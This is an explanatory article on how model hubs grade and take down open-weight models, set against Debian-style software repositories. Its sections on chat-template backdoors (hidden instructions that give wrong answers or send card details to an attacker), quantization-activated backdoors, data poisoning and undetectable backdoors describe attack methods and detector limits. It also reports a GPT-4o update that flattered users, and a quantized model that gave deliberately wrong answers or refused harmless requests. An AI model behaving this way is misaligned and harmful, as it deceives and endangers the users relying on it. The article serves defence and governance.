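# Grading and withdrawing models on open-weight model hubs

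## What model hubs distribute, and why they grade and withdraw it

A model hub is a website where people upload AI models for others to find and download. The largest is Hugging Face, a New York company. Alibaba runs another hub, ModelScope, in China. Civitai focuses on models that generate images. Ollama, a program for running language models on a personal computer, has its own model library.

Hubs exist because many developers publish the weights of their models, the numbers that training adjusts. A large language model has billions of them. Anyone with the weights and suitable software can run the model, alter it and pass it on. A model that people can download is open-weight, even if its licence forbids certain uses. The makers of closed models keep the weights on their own servers and answer requests over the internet, so they can watch what users do and cut them off, which isn't possible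 when users have their own copy of the weights.

The hub is therefore one of the last points where a single organisation can act on a model before copies spread. It can grade an artifact, meaning anything it distributes, by publishing which checks the artifact has passed. It can also withdraw an artifact, which can mean anything from hiding it in search results to deleting it. Publishers withdraw their own models too, but a withdrawal that the hub imposes is called a takedown.

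*Moderating model marketplaces* (Gorwa and Veale, 2024) traces the design of model hubs to sites for sharing source code, such as SourceForge (1999) and GitHub (2008), and to Algorithmia, a Seattle start-up founded in 2013 that hosted other people's algorithms and took a fee on each query. Algorithmia had a little over 4,500 algorithms in 2018. Later hubs kept the code-sharing features and added ways to try a model in the browser or deploy it with a click.

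### What a repository holds and how a program fetches it

Each model on a hub has a repository, a named folder with its files and their history. Hugging Face builds its repositories on Git, a version-control system, so visitors can see every saved change and compare versions. A typical repository for a language model contains the weights, often split over several large files, and a configuration file with the model's dimensions, such as its number of layers. It also contains a chat template, a small program that turns a conversation into the single text the model reads. The model card is the page where the publisher describes the model's uses, limits, biases and test results, so it is not an independent assessment.

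Tens of thousands of repositories also include Python code, usually because the model has a new architecture that the standard libraries do not support yet. Loading one of these models runs code written by a stranger.

Many downloads happen without anyone opening a web page. A program calls a library function with the name of a file and the name of its repository, which consists of the owner's account, a slash and the model's name. In an example from Hugging Face's *Hub Python Library documentation*, the repository is "lysandre/arxiv-nlp" and the file is "config.json". The library downloads the file into a folder on the user's disk and returns its location. By default, it takes the latest version from the repository's main branch, but the caller can request a particular revision, for example by its commit hash, a 40-character string that identifies one fixed state of the repository.

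Whether a program fetches a model by name or by hash affects both grading and withdrawal. The owner can change the files behind a name at any time, so a program that fetches by name will pick up malicious updates as well as repairs. A program that fetches by hash gets the same bytes every time, so it receives neither. A grade has to attach to a hash because a check of one revision doesn't cover the next.

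### Fine-tunes, adapters and quantized copies

Much of what hubs hold is derived from other models. A fine-tune is a model trained further on extra data. In 2022 Yannic Kilcher, a Swiss machine learning researcher, took GPT-J, an open language model from the group EleutherAI, and trained it on more than 130 million posts from the politics board of the forum 4chan. The resulting model, GPT-4chan, wrote like the board's users. A fine-tune of this kind is a full set of weights, as large as the original.

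An adapter is much smaller than a full model because it holds only a correction to the original weights, and it does nothing without them. In the most common method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), the software replaces a weight matrix W with W + BA, where B is tall and narrow and A is short and wide. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. If B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, together they contain 131,072 numbers, less than one per cent as many. An illustrator might publish an adapter on Civitai that makes a general image model draw in a particular style.

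A quantized copy stores a model's weights at lower precision. The software divides the weights into small blocks, keeps one scaling factor s for each block, and replaces each weight w with a small whole number q so that s × q is close to w. A model with 7 billion weights takes up 14 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and roughly 4 gigabytes at 4 bits, which is small enough for many laptops. The rounding shifts every weight a little, so the copy behaves slightly differently from the original.

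Users also merge models by combining the weights of two or more. All of these derivatives differ from their parent in their bytes and therefore in their hashes, so a hub that blocks the parent's hash will not catch them.

### Three file formats

Weights are distributed in several formats, and the choice matters for safety because one common format, pickle, can run code. Pickle is Python's general method for saving an object to disk, and the "pytorch_model.bin" files frequent in older repositories use it. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding the object. Those instructions can call other functions on the computer, and opening the file is enough to run them. heise online's *Hugging Face*, a German news report on malicious pickle files, notes that the company points out the risk in its own documentation.

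Safetensors removes that possibility. A file such as "model.safetensors" starts with a short header that lists each block of weights and its position, and the rest is only numbers. The loader rejects a file whose declared blocks do not fill it exactly, so the file has no room for extra material.

GGUF is the format for running models locally with programs such as llama.cpp and LM Studio. People who want a chatbot on a laptop typically download a single GGUF file with quantized weights. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) describes the layout as a header and a table of settings, a table of the weight blocks, padding, and then the weights. The settings include the chat template. Runtimes read only the byte ranges that the header points to, so a GGUF file, unlike a safetensors file, can have unread data at its end.

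None of the formats guarantees how a model will behave. Safetensors models also have chat templates, stored in a separate file, and the weights are hard to inspect in any format.

### Size and ownership

On 3 September 2026 the chip maker Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (Huang, 2026), the announcement by Nvidia's chief executive, lists more than 3 million models, 500,000 datasets and 1 million applications on the hub, with more than 18 million users and over 200,000 companies. On 26 November Düzgün scanned every public model repository on the hub and counted 3,273,389. Both model figures count repositories, and one popular model can account for many of them through its fine-tunes and converted copies.

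Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face has not closed. As of 4 December, the plan was still to complete it in the first half of 2027, subject to regulatory approval (EconoTimes, *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal*, 2026). One obstacle is the US Justice Department, which has asked whether the deal would give Nvidia control of a key distribution point for AI (Stan, *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*, 2026). By late November, the department was reviewing the deal alongside a broader antitrust investigation of Nvidia (The Straits Times, *What are the various US federal and state probes faced by Nvidia*).

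One owner's rules have wide effects because much software downloads models from this one site by name. If the hub removes a repository, later downloads of it fail everywhere. Outside constraints on those rules were weak in 2023, when Gorwa and Veale found that hubs fell between the main laws on platforms and on AI and were regulating themselves without clear legal guidance.

Huang has promised that Hugging Face will stay open to every model builder and will not require Nvidia hardware. The announcement lists safety and model evaluation among the things Nvidia can help improve, but it contains no rule about who decides on removals or by what standard. Nvidia describes itself as the largest contributor of open models and data to the site, with more than 500 models there. If the deal closes and the hub then grades models, Nvidia will be grading its own releases alongside its competitors'.

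### Four reasons for withdrawal

Some files attack the user's computer when the user loads the model or runs a script that came with it, though the model itself may work well. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) documents an imitation of an OpenAI release whose loading script fetched data-stealing malware. It had reached Hugging Face's trending list, with over 200,000 downloads, when the site removed it in May 2026. Because the attack doesn't depend on what the model learned, a repair can leave the weights unchanged. Düzgün's tool, for example, rebuilds a clean GGUF file around the same weights. Few people would defend keeping such a file online, but it is hard to find the file and to reach those who have already opened it.

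Other models do harm through how their weights behave, even though nothing is wrong with their files. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. A coding model might write sound programs unless the request mentions a certain company, and then leave a security hole in the code. A malware scanner can't detect this, because no malicious code exists until the model writes it, and ordinary tests will miss it unless they happen to include the trigger. The backdoor can also carry over to quantized copies and fine-tunes, since they are made from the same weights.

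A chat template can produce a similar effect even when the weights are sound, by inserting secret instructions into the conversation when a trigger phrase appears. Düzgün found this method in real use in November 2026. Because a template is readable text, users can fix the model by replacing it, which nobody can do for a backdoor in the weights.

A hub may also remove a model because its purpose or training data breaks a law or rule, even if the model has no technical fault. Gorwa and Veale explain that these cases are difficult because models both contain content and work as tools. A generative model can memorise and reproduce parts of its training material, so a hub that stores the weights may be storing copyrighted text. The same model can serve a researcher who studies hate speech and a person who wants to produce it in bulk. And with some further training, a general-purpose model can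 often do what the removed one did. The hub then has to make a judgement about use, and its users will dispute it.

Finally, publishers withdraw their own releases. A company may have uploaded the wrong version, chosen a licence that the parent model's terms do not allow, or discovered that somebody leaked weights it never meant to publish. These models may be harmless, and people who have built products on them may want them to stay available. The Partnership on AI's *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain*, which came out of a workshop the non-profit held with GitHub in April 2024, recommends that developers and hubs set criteria in advance for when to stop hosting a model or change its licence. It adds that once the weights are released, the original developers effectively cannot shut down systems that others have built on them.

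Anyone who already has a copy needs to know which of these reasons applied. The owner of an infected file should check the computer it ran on. If the model was backdoored, the computer may be fine, but the model's past output and any models derived from it are suspect. A licensing mistake is a matter for a lawyer. A hub that replaces the repository with a bare error page doesn't tell people which of these happened.

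### Grades, audience labels and access conditions

Hubs mark models in several ways that are easy to confuse. A grade, or tier, records what somebody has checked, for example that the files contain no executable code. An audience label, such as a warning about sexual content, indicates who should see the model. An access condition limits who may download it, usually through gating, which requires users to identify themselves or accept terms before the download starts.

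Gating, testing, content labels, file safety and popularity vary independently. A gated model may come from a laboratory that tested it thoroughly or from a stranger, with no testing by anyone. An image adapter labeled as adult content may be safe to open. The trending list shows only that many people downloaded something.

A grade can do little to settle an objection to a model's purpose, as GPT-4chan shows. Kilcher had deployed the model on the board that supplied its training data, where it posted more than 30,000 times, and had also put it on Hugging Face for download. The site had no content policy that covered the case. Three days later, its chief executive, Clément Delangue, said that he did not support the experiment, but that the model could stay if Kilcher added more disclaimers and switched off the browser demo and one-click deployment. Those changes would have kept casual visitors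 away while leaving the files available to people with some technical skill. The staff then decided to block access altogether, and one user objected that "a model is a tool". Inspecting the files would not have resolved the argument, because the model worked as Kilcher intended.

There is also disagreement about how much a hub should check. The Partnership on AI suggests that hubs could review a model's documentation and the evidence of its testing, either after a complaint or, for some models, before the upload goes live. It also lists the objections that advance review is a poor fit for a field where developers upload unfinished work and improve it in public, and that it could turn the hub from a neutral host into a publisher. Tiers partly avoid these problems because a hub can keep an unreviewed model online and label it as unreviewed, without vouching for it or making its author wait.

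## How model files differ from software packages

How much a hub can check depends on what reviewers can see in its files. A software package is a bundle of code that an installer such as pip (for Python) or npm (for JavaScript) downloads from a public repository. Most of the data on a model hub is numbers, so a hub can't simply adopt the methods that software repositories use to grade and withdraw packages.

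### Reading a change

Anyone can read the lines that changed between two versions of an open-source package. If the new version adds code that sends the user's passwords to an unknown server, a reviewer can point to that code. Comparing two versions of a model's weights yields billions of small differences, and nobody can tell by looking at them whether the model got better at French or learned a hidden trigger.

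Choksi, Mandel and Benthall (2025), in *The Brief and Wondrous Life of Open Models*, connect this to how people work together. Programmers can trace and dispute each line of a program, while training obscures the individual choices that shaped a model. Of the 1,122,334 Hugging Face models in their data, only 8.5 per cent had any comments or proposed changes. Most models lack the crowd of readers who might notice something odd in a popular package.

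Some software projects also offer a reproducible build, which lets anyone compile the published source code into exactly the same file and so confirm that the download came from that source. Hardly any model allows this. Repeating a large training run is too expensive for a reviewer, and parallel hardware can introduce small differences even between runs with identical settings. The training data is usually missing as well. Choksi and colleagues cite a count in which 14 per cent of models declared their training datasets.

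A grade for weights therefore has to be based on tests of the model's behaviour or on trust in the publisher. Complaints are also harder to settle, because someone who reports a backdoored model has to produce the trigger and demonstrate what it does, while someone who reports a malicious package can quote the code.

### Repairing a fault

A package's maintainers can fix a fault by changing the few lines that cause it. To fix a fault in a model's weights, its makers have to produce new weights by training the model further or starting again. This training can change how the model behaves on unrelated tasks, so users have to test the replacement as if it were a different model. Often there is no replacement, because publishers rarely update a model after release.

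Knowing where a fault shows up in a model's weights isn't enough to repair it. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, planted backdoors in small language models and identified a trigger word from the changes training had made to certain early layers. But when Khilar reset all the weights the method had examined to their original values, the backdoor still worked on 97 per cent of triggered prompts.

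*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026), the final report of TrojAI, a US intelligence research programme on backdoors, concludes that removing a backdoor without damaging the model's normal performance is an unsolved problem. Attempts to remove a backdoor can weaken it, but the defender cannot be certain that the model is clean. One specialised form of training did improve removal in the tested models, even when the defender did not know the trigger (*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, 2026).

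A hub should therefore treat repaired weights as a new, ungraded artifact and expect that a withdrawal will leave some users without a replacement. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) contrasts two OpenAI models. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, which it runs on its own servers, and restored the previous version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It can't do this for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with over 3 million monthly downloads from Hugging Face, because it can't reach the copies users have downloaded.

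### Dependency and descent

A package usually relies on other packages, which it lists with the versions it accepts. If one of these has a security hole, its maintainers publish a fix, and the programs that depend on it can get the fix at the next installation without changing their own code.

Unlike a dependent package, a fine-tune contains a complete, altered copy of its parent's weights, so correcting the parent has no effect on it. Its maker would have to repeat the fine-tuning on the corrected version. An adapter is closer to a dependent package because it needs the original model to work, and the loading software often fetches that model by name. A corrected parent can therefore reach an adapter's users, but the adapter was fitted to the old weights and may work badly with the new ones.

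Because of this difference, a parent model's fine-tunes keep running with the parent's fault after a hub deletes the parent. Deleting a widely used package, by contrast, makes the programs that need it fail to install, so their developers notice at once. A takedown meant to remove a model's fault also has to cover the models descended from it.

Models have many descendants, often made by strangers. Developers typically release full-precision weights and leave it to volunteers to make the smaller GGUF copies that people run on their own machines. Fogel, Hofman and colleagues counted more than 1.8 million GGUF files in about 180,000 Hugging Face repositories in April 2026 (*Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, 2026). Casper and colleagues point out that long chains of modification, often across several countries, give a single bad actor more chances to add a backdoor and make it harder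 to establish who is responsible.

A parent model's grade cannot pass to its descendants, because later training may have changed them in any way. A record of the parent still helps reviewers, because some of the best detectors compare a fine-tuned model with its parent.

### Size and changing names

Many software packages are small enough that a repository can unpack and scan every upload. Model files can be tens or hundreds of gigabytes, and a reviewer who wants to test a model's behaviour also needs hardware that can run it.

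In *Trust at Inference Time*, a survey for the software company Splunk, Hodgkinson set out to collect the chat templates of the 156,838 GGUF models that Hugging Face listed in January 2026. Downloading every file in full was impractical, so the tool requested only about the first 20 megabytes, which hold the settings, including the chat template. After a rewrite in a faster programming language, it took about ten seconds per repository. There is no such shortcut for testing how the weights behave, so a hub can read the settings of every model it hosts but has to choose which models to run.

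A package repository usually ties each version number to a fixed file, but the files under a model repository's name can change. If a withdrawal notice gives only the model's name, a user who downloaded it in March can't tell whether the March files were bad. A grade or a withdrawal notice therefore needs the hash of the whole revision. A hash of the weights file alone isn't enough, because a new chat template in a separate file can change the model's behaviour while the weights stay identical.

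### Three places where a compromise can sit

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) divides a language model into code and weights, and notes that an attacker can tamper with either. Hubs benefit from treating metadata separately, especially the chat template, because scanners can read it but mostly haven't checked it.

The loading code includes pickle files and any Python scripts in the repository. This part most resembles ordinary software, and Microsoft recommends malware scanning as a first line of defence. Hugging Face compares uploads with known malware, checks pickle files for unsafe instructions and runs scanners from two security companies, Protect AI and JFrog. A scanner can list the functions that a pickle file would call without loading the file, but it can't always determine whether a call is hostile. If a script downloads something else when it runs,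 the scanner can detect the download command but can't inspect what is downloaded. The hub can, however, check automatically whether the repository contains anything that executes on loading. If the repository holds only safetensors weights and plain settings, the danger from loading code is largely gone.

A chat template is a program too, usually written in a small language called Jinja2, and the software that runs the model executes it at every request. In 2024 researchers disclosed that llama-cpp-python, a popular library for running GGUF models, rendered templates without a sandbox, so a malicious template could run arbitrary code on the user's computer. Version 0.2.72 fixed this. A sandbox doesn't stop a template from adding harmful text to the conversation, because adding text is a template's normal function. All of that text is available to a scanner, but detecting the harm requires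 predicting what the text will make the model do.

A model's weights contain no code for a malware scanner to match, so a model can pass a scan and still have a backdoor in its weights. Finding such a backdoor requires analysing the weights or running the model.

### Testing chat-template backdoors

Fogel and colleagues, from Pillar Security and Fujitsu, measured how a malicious template affects a model with sound weights. They tested 18 models from seven families, ranging from roughly 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. In one experiment, whenever the phrase "please answer precisely" appeared, the altered template added a hidden instruction to give plausible but wrong answers. They ran each model with both the clean and the altered template, with and without the phrase, using 500 factual questions for each combination.

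Average accuracy fell from 90 per cent to 15 per cent when the altered template and the phrase were both present. It hardly changed in the other combinations, so a buyer who ran an ordinary benchmark would have seen a normal model. The wrong answers were fluent. For example, when asked what career Nikola Tesla's father had planned for him, a clean model said the priesthood and the compromised one said medicine.

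Another template made the models insert a web address of the attacker's choice when the user asked for references. The address appeared in about 90 per cent of the answers when it was to be visible, and in 81 per cent when it had to be hidden in the page's code. It never appeared without both the altered template and the phrase. The researchers repeated the tests on three of the models with four inference engines, the programs that run models: llama.cpp, Ollama, vLLM and SGLang. Success rates differed by less than 5 per cent on average, because all four engines execute the template before the model receives any input.

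The consequences are worse when a model can take actions. The team gave a poisoned model to browser-use, an open-source program that lets a model operate a web browser, and asked it to buy two items from a mock shop. In all four runs that reached the checkout, the agent sent the customer's name, address and full card details to the researchers' server, then completed the purchase as normal.

Poisoned files that the team uploaded to Hugging Face passed every automated scan. The scanners worked as designed, but none of them checked what the templates meant. The team reported the problem to Hugging Face and LM Studio, and neither had committed to a fix when the paper appeared.

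A reviewer can extract the template from a GGUF file and compare it line by line with the original publisher's. This shows any added instructions, but it would also raise many false alarms because many honest users customise their templates. Fogel and colleagues suggest that hubs search for code that looks for a fixed phrase in the user's message and then adds a system instruction. Such a scan would have flagged both poisoned files in their tests, although an attacker who expects it could disguise the pattern. Fogel (2026), in *From Discovery to Large-Scale Validation*, also wants model providers to sign their templates cryptographically, so that users can confirm where a template came from.

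Reviewing every template on a hub is realistic because there are few distinct ones. In January 2026, Hodgkinson narrowed the metadata of roughly 156,000 files to about 50 templates worth reading and found none that were malicious. Ten months later, Düzgün found template backdoors in real use.

### Models that change when quantized

*Mind the Gap* (Egashira, Staab et al., 2025) showed that an attacker can make a quantized copy of a model behave very differently from the original, though users usually assume the copy is only slightly worse. Quantization rounds many different weights to the same low-precision value. An attacker can therefore train a model to misbehave, then retrain it to behave well while keeping its weights within a range that still rounds to the misbehaving version. The attacker publishes the well-behaved model, and the bad behaviour returns when an honest volunteer converts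 it to GGUF.

The team tested the attack on three models, Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion and 3 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion, and on nine GGUF quantization types. A single altered model could target all nine at once. The largest differences between the full-precision and the quantized versions of Llama were:

| Attack | Full precision | Quantized | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code with security holes | 0.0% of completions | 88.7% | 88.7 points |
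| Answers that mention McDonald's | 0.9% | 85.9% | 85.0 points |
| Refusals of harmless requests | 1.6% | 31.7% | 30.1 points |

These are the worst cases, but the other types were also vulnerable. For insecure code, the gap exceeded 50 points in all nine types. At full precision, the altered model looked safer than the untouched Llama, whose code was free of detected security holes in only 71.5 per cent of completions. Its score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, was within a point of the original's. A hub that tested the published weights and gave them a good grade would direct people towards the attack.

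The danger varies with the quantization method. When the team tried their GGUF attack on models quantized with HQQ or GPTQ instead, it still made the models write insecure code, but it almost entirely failed to make them mention McDonald's. The team also tested a defence, adding a little random noise to the weights before quantizing. The right amount restored the original level of code security without much loss of ability, but it was ten times as large for the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model as for Llama, and the team could find it only by trial.

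A hub therefore needs to test the quantized file that people will run. It should also be slow to blame the volunteer who uploaded a misbehaving copy, because they may have followed the normal procedure with a poisoned original.

### Limits on finding backdoors in weights

An attacker can plant a backdoor in an honest publisher's model without touching the weights. Developers train large models on text from the internet, and the attacker can place poisoned documents there. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports tests on models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, trained from scratch on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens (word pieces). About 250 poisoned documents compromised models of every size to a similar degree, although the largest were trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. A grade therefore can't rest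 only on trust in the publisher's honesty.

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that in some cases even a thorough examination of a model's weights cannot reveal a backdoor. In its example, a bank pays a company to train a classifier that approves or rejects loan applications. The company delivers an accurate classifier but keeps a secret key, which lets it change any application slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the requested sum, so that the classifier approves it.

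In their definition, an honest training procedure produces a classifier h that answers +1 or −1. A dishonest one produces a classifier g and a key. With the key, another procedure can turn any input x into a very similar input x′ for which g(x′) = −g(x). The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell g from h noticeably better than by guessing. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.

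The paper shows that any classifier can be altered to flip its answer when the input contains a valid digital signature, a code that anyone can check but only the holder of a key can create. Observers who can only submit inputs and see the answers would have to forge a signature to find even one input on which the altered classifier differs from the original. This result matters less for a hub than for companies that sell access to a closed model, because a hub has the weights and can look for the signature checker.

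The result that affects hubs is that a backdoor can be undetectable even to observers who can see all the weights and the training data. The attacker follows the prescribed training algorithm and cheats only in choosing its random numbers. The proof covers two simple kinds of model: random Fourier features, and networks with a single hidden layer of random weights. It also assumes that some mathematical problems are hard, such as finding short vectors in a lattice or a hidden cluster in a random graph. Researchers widely believe these assumptions, but nobody has proved them. The theorem doesn't show that every backdoor is undetectable, and it doesn't cover large language models.

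Later work has extended the limit towards practical models. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) covers language models but relies on a form of program scrambling that remains impractical. In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026), Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues planted provably undetectable backdoors in ordinary pretrained image classifiers, with over 93 per cent attack success on one standard dataset and a loss of up to about 8 points of accuracy. They proved that no efficient test can distinguish the backdoored weights from the original weights with harmless random noise added. In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026), Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa proved a stronger result for a large class of feedforward networks. The backdoored and clean models are so close statistically that even unlimited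 computing power would not be enough to tell them apart.

All of these constructions need an attacker who controls the training process or writes to the weights directly. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that an attacker who works only through the labels of poisoned examples can't hide a trigger rule in this way. If the attacker's training procedure takes m examples, each labelled as trigger or non-trigger, and produces a model that reacts correctly to new ones, a defender with m labelled examples can run the same procedure to get a model that recognises the triggers with the same error rate. The attacker therefore can't teach the model a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn.

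However, the defender needs those examples, and a hub that has just received an unfamiliar model has none. The theorem is therefore more useful after an incident, when investigators have collected inputs that set off the backdoor. It concerns reconstructing a trigger rule and does not guarantee that anyone will notice the backdoor.

### What detectors achieved in 2026

Practical detectors find many common backdoors. The scanner that Microsoft announced in February looks for three signs. Backdoored models tend to repeat the examples that planted the backdoor, focus on the trigger while largely ignoring the rest of the prompt, and often react to just part of a trigger. The scanner makes the model generate text, extracts suspicious strings and ranks them by these signs, without knowing the trigger or the hidden behaviour. It caught 36 of 41 models with fixed-response backdoors and raised no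 false alarms on 13 clean ones, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*.

A test on 13 clean models is too small to justify scanning a whole hub. A scanner that wrongly flagged a fifth of all clean models would have about a one in 20 chance of flagging none of the 13. Even a scanner with a 1 per cent false alarm rate would wrongly flag some 33,000 of Hugging Face's 3.27 million model repositories.

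The scanner is also weaker when the trigger is a subject or a style. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tests the scanner's premise on a model whose backdoor responds to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Only one of the 512 texts the model generated without a prompt was related to the backdoor.

Reviewers are better at finding backdoors when they have the model's parent. Khilar's method subtracts the parent's weights from the fine-tune's, measures how strongly the difference acts on each word piece in the vocabulary, and compares the result with a few clean fine-tunes of the same parent. It does this without running the suspect model. For a model with the trigger "Quartz ledger:", it ranked "ledger" first among 49,152 word pieces. Its top candidate was part of the real trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors across two kinds of small model. But an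 attacker who knew the method and trained against it escaped detection without weakening the backdoor.

Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, compared several methods of this kind on backdoored versions of Qwen3.5-4B. The best one placed a word that described the hidden behaviour among its first ten candidates in 11 of 12 settings. No single method withstood both evasions they tried. They also trained control models on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. One method that looks for triggers ranked the trigger just as high in a control as in a backdoored model, so a suspicious word does not show that a model has a backdoor until someone checks what the word does.

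Results on small models may not carry over to large ones. In *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) separated poisoned from clean adapters with 100 per cent accuracy on three model families of 2 to 3 billion parameters. Khilar cites other work in which this approach fell from a perfect score at 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 at 7 billion, on a scale where 0.5 is chance. Reese and colleagues found the same pattern across the TrojAI programme, where searching for the trigger held up better than analysing weights but took far more computing power. They regard large language models as an unsolved problem.

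A detector for a hub must also recognise clean models. The scanner in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) labelled four of five backdoored artifacts as backdoored, but it labelled the fifth and all 17 clean ones "suspicious". It could help an investigator decide where to look first, but a hub couldn't use it to admit models to a higher tier. Reese and colleagues add that a model can acquire something like a backdoor by accident, for example by learning to recognise cows from the grass around them. Finding such a weakness doesn't show that the publisher did anything wrong.

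Hubs also often lack a trusted parent model to compare with. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) provides a benchmark for this situation, with about 800 backdoored models. It assumes a defender who has the weights and knows which behaviour to worry about, but has no training data or clean reference model. Given the evidence so far, a confirmed trigger is good grounds for a takedown. After a clean scan, a hub can justifiably state only which detector it ran and what kinds of backdoor that detector can find.

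### Packages and models compared

| Software package | Model counterpart | Consequence for grading and withdrawal |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers can read the code and each change to it | Weights are numbers without a readable source | Grades rest on tests or on trust in the publisher, and a complaint needs a demonstration |
| Some projects let anyone rebuild the identical file | Data is usually private and training too costly to repeat | The hub can't confirm how the publisher made the weights |
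| Maintainers patch the faulty lines | Makers have to produce new weights | The replacement starts without a grade, and there may be no replacement |
| Programs pick up fixes from the packages they depend on | A fine-tune contains a changed copy of its parent | Fixing or deleting the parent leaves the fault in its descendants |
| Conversion to another file format normally preserves what a program does | Quantization can bring out hidden behaviour | The hub has to test the copy that people run |
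| Files are often small enough to scan in full | Files run to many gigabytes | Cheap checks can cover everything, but costly tests only a selection |
| A version number usually stands for one fixed file | A repository name can lead to new files at any time | Grades and warnings must identify the revision |
| Malicious behaviour sits in code | It can sit in loading code, the chat template or the weights | Each place needs its own check, and passing one proves nothing about the others |

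## Maturity tiers in software repositories

The best-known grades for software packages hardly depend on anyone reading the code, although anyone can. Repositories base them on how long a package has been in circulation, on automatic tests or on who built it, and a model hub could use the same evidence. The most elaborate example is Debian, a free Linux-based operating system that volunteers assemble from tens of thousands of packages.

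### How a package moves up through Debian

Debian keeps its packages in three main collections: unstable, testing and stable. Developers upload each new version to unstable. The program britney regularly compares unstable with testing and copies over the versions that qualify. Debian's description of the testing distribution lists the conditions:

- The version has spent 10, 5 or 2 days in unstable, depending on the urgency of the upload.
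- It has compiled on every type of processor for which Debian already offered the package.
- It has no release-critical bugs (faults with a severity of serious, grave or critical) that the version in testing lacks.
- Testing contains everything the package depends on, or will receive it at the same time.
- Installing the new version in testing breaks nothing already there.

Many packages also come with automatic tests, and britney holds back a version that makes any of these tests fail, including those of packages that depend on it. Gevers (2026), in *bits from the release team*, announced that britney now also blocks new packages that an independent rebuild can't reproduce, as well as packages that used to be reproducible and no longer are. Gevers added in a follow-up message that maintainers can ask for exceptions.

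Debian's *A short introduction to migrations* explains that most of these checks compare the new version with the one it would replace. Britney blocks a version waiting in unstable if someone reports a grave bug in it, but lets it through if the version in testing has the same bug, because testing would be no worse off. A package's presence in testing therefore means that a few days passed without anyone reporting a serious new fault, but it doesn't mean that anyone examined the code.

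Anyone can file a report in Debian's bug tracker, and one release-critical report against the version in unstable is enough to stop its promotion, according to a 2018 message on a Debian mailing list. The release team, the volunteers who prepare each stable version, can also intervene by hand. Debian's *Hints* documents the one-line instructions they give britney to block a version, change its waiting time, ignore a failed test or remove a package from testing.

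According to Debian Wiki's *Package removal requests*, the ftp-master team, which runs Debian's archive, removes packages from unstable, mostly at the maintainer's request and usually only once no other packages depend on them. Requests for testing and stable go to the release managers, who very rarely take anything out of stable. In testing, a script sends a warning and then removes packages with unresolved release-critical bugs, along with everything that depends on them. It skips "key packages", on which much of the system relies. According to a Debian Wiki page on the procedure, maintainers can prevent a removal by fixing the bug, correcting the record of which versions it affects, or lowering its severity if it isn't really release-critical.

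A hub could copy this difference in effort by letting one credible complaint keep a model out of a higher tier while staff investigate, but requiring much stronger evidence to delete it.

### The freeze into stable

Roughly every two years, Debian turns testing into the next stable release by gradually tightening the rules for entering it. The Debian freeze policy for trixie, which came out in August 2025, had four stages:

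| Start | Stage | How a new version could enter testing |
|---|---|---|
| 15 March 2025 | Transition and toolchain freeze | After the normal 2, 5 or 10 days, although developers were supposed to stop making large changes |
| 15 April | Soft freeze | After at least 10 days. Packages that were not in testing could no longer enter, even if they had been there before |
| 15 May | Hard freeze | After 20 days if the package had good automatic tests and was not a key package. Otherwise only with the release team's approval |
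| 27 July | Full freeze | Only with the release team's approval |

To get that approval, a maintainer has to send the team a line-by-line comparison of the two versions and justify the changes. The team accepts little besides small fixes. At this stage someone other than the maintainer reads the changes, but only because there are few of them. On release day, testing becomes stable, and from then on it receives mainly security fixes and other important repairs (Debian's *Lifecycle Overview* describes the whole cycle). Stable's users get software that has changed little for months, but they have to run old versions.

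A hub can't review weights line by line, but it could freeze the weights of a revision that has passed its tests and then accept only changes that reviewers can read, such as a correction to the chat template.

### Curated collections beside open ones

Arch Linux, a distribution for people who want the newest software, keeps packages built and signed by its own maintainers in official repositories. In the separate Arch User Repository (AUR), anyone with an account can publish a build recipe, a short script that downloads a program and prepares it for installation. Arch advises users to read a recipe before running it. Maintainers can adopt popular AUR packages into the official repositories. In July 2025, Arch removed several AUR packages that installed a remote-control trojan.

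Arch Linux's standard installer, pacman, doesn't fetch from the Arch User Repository (AUR). Users have to download a recipe and build the package themselves, or install a helper program, so installing from the AUR takes a deliberate step. On Hugging Face, the same function call downloads a laboratory's flagship model and a stranger's upload. If a hub showed its tiers only on web pages, programs that fetch models by name would ignore them.

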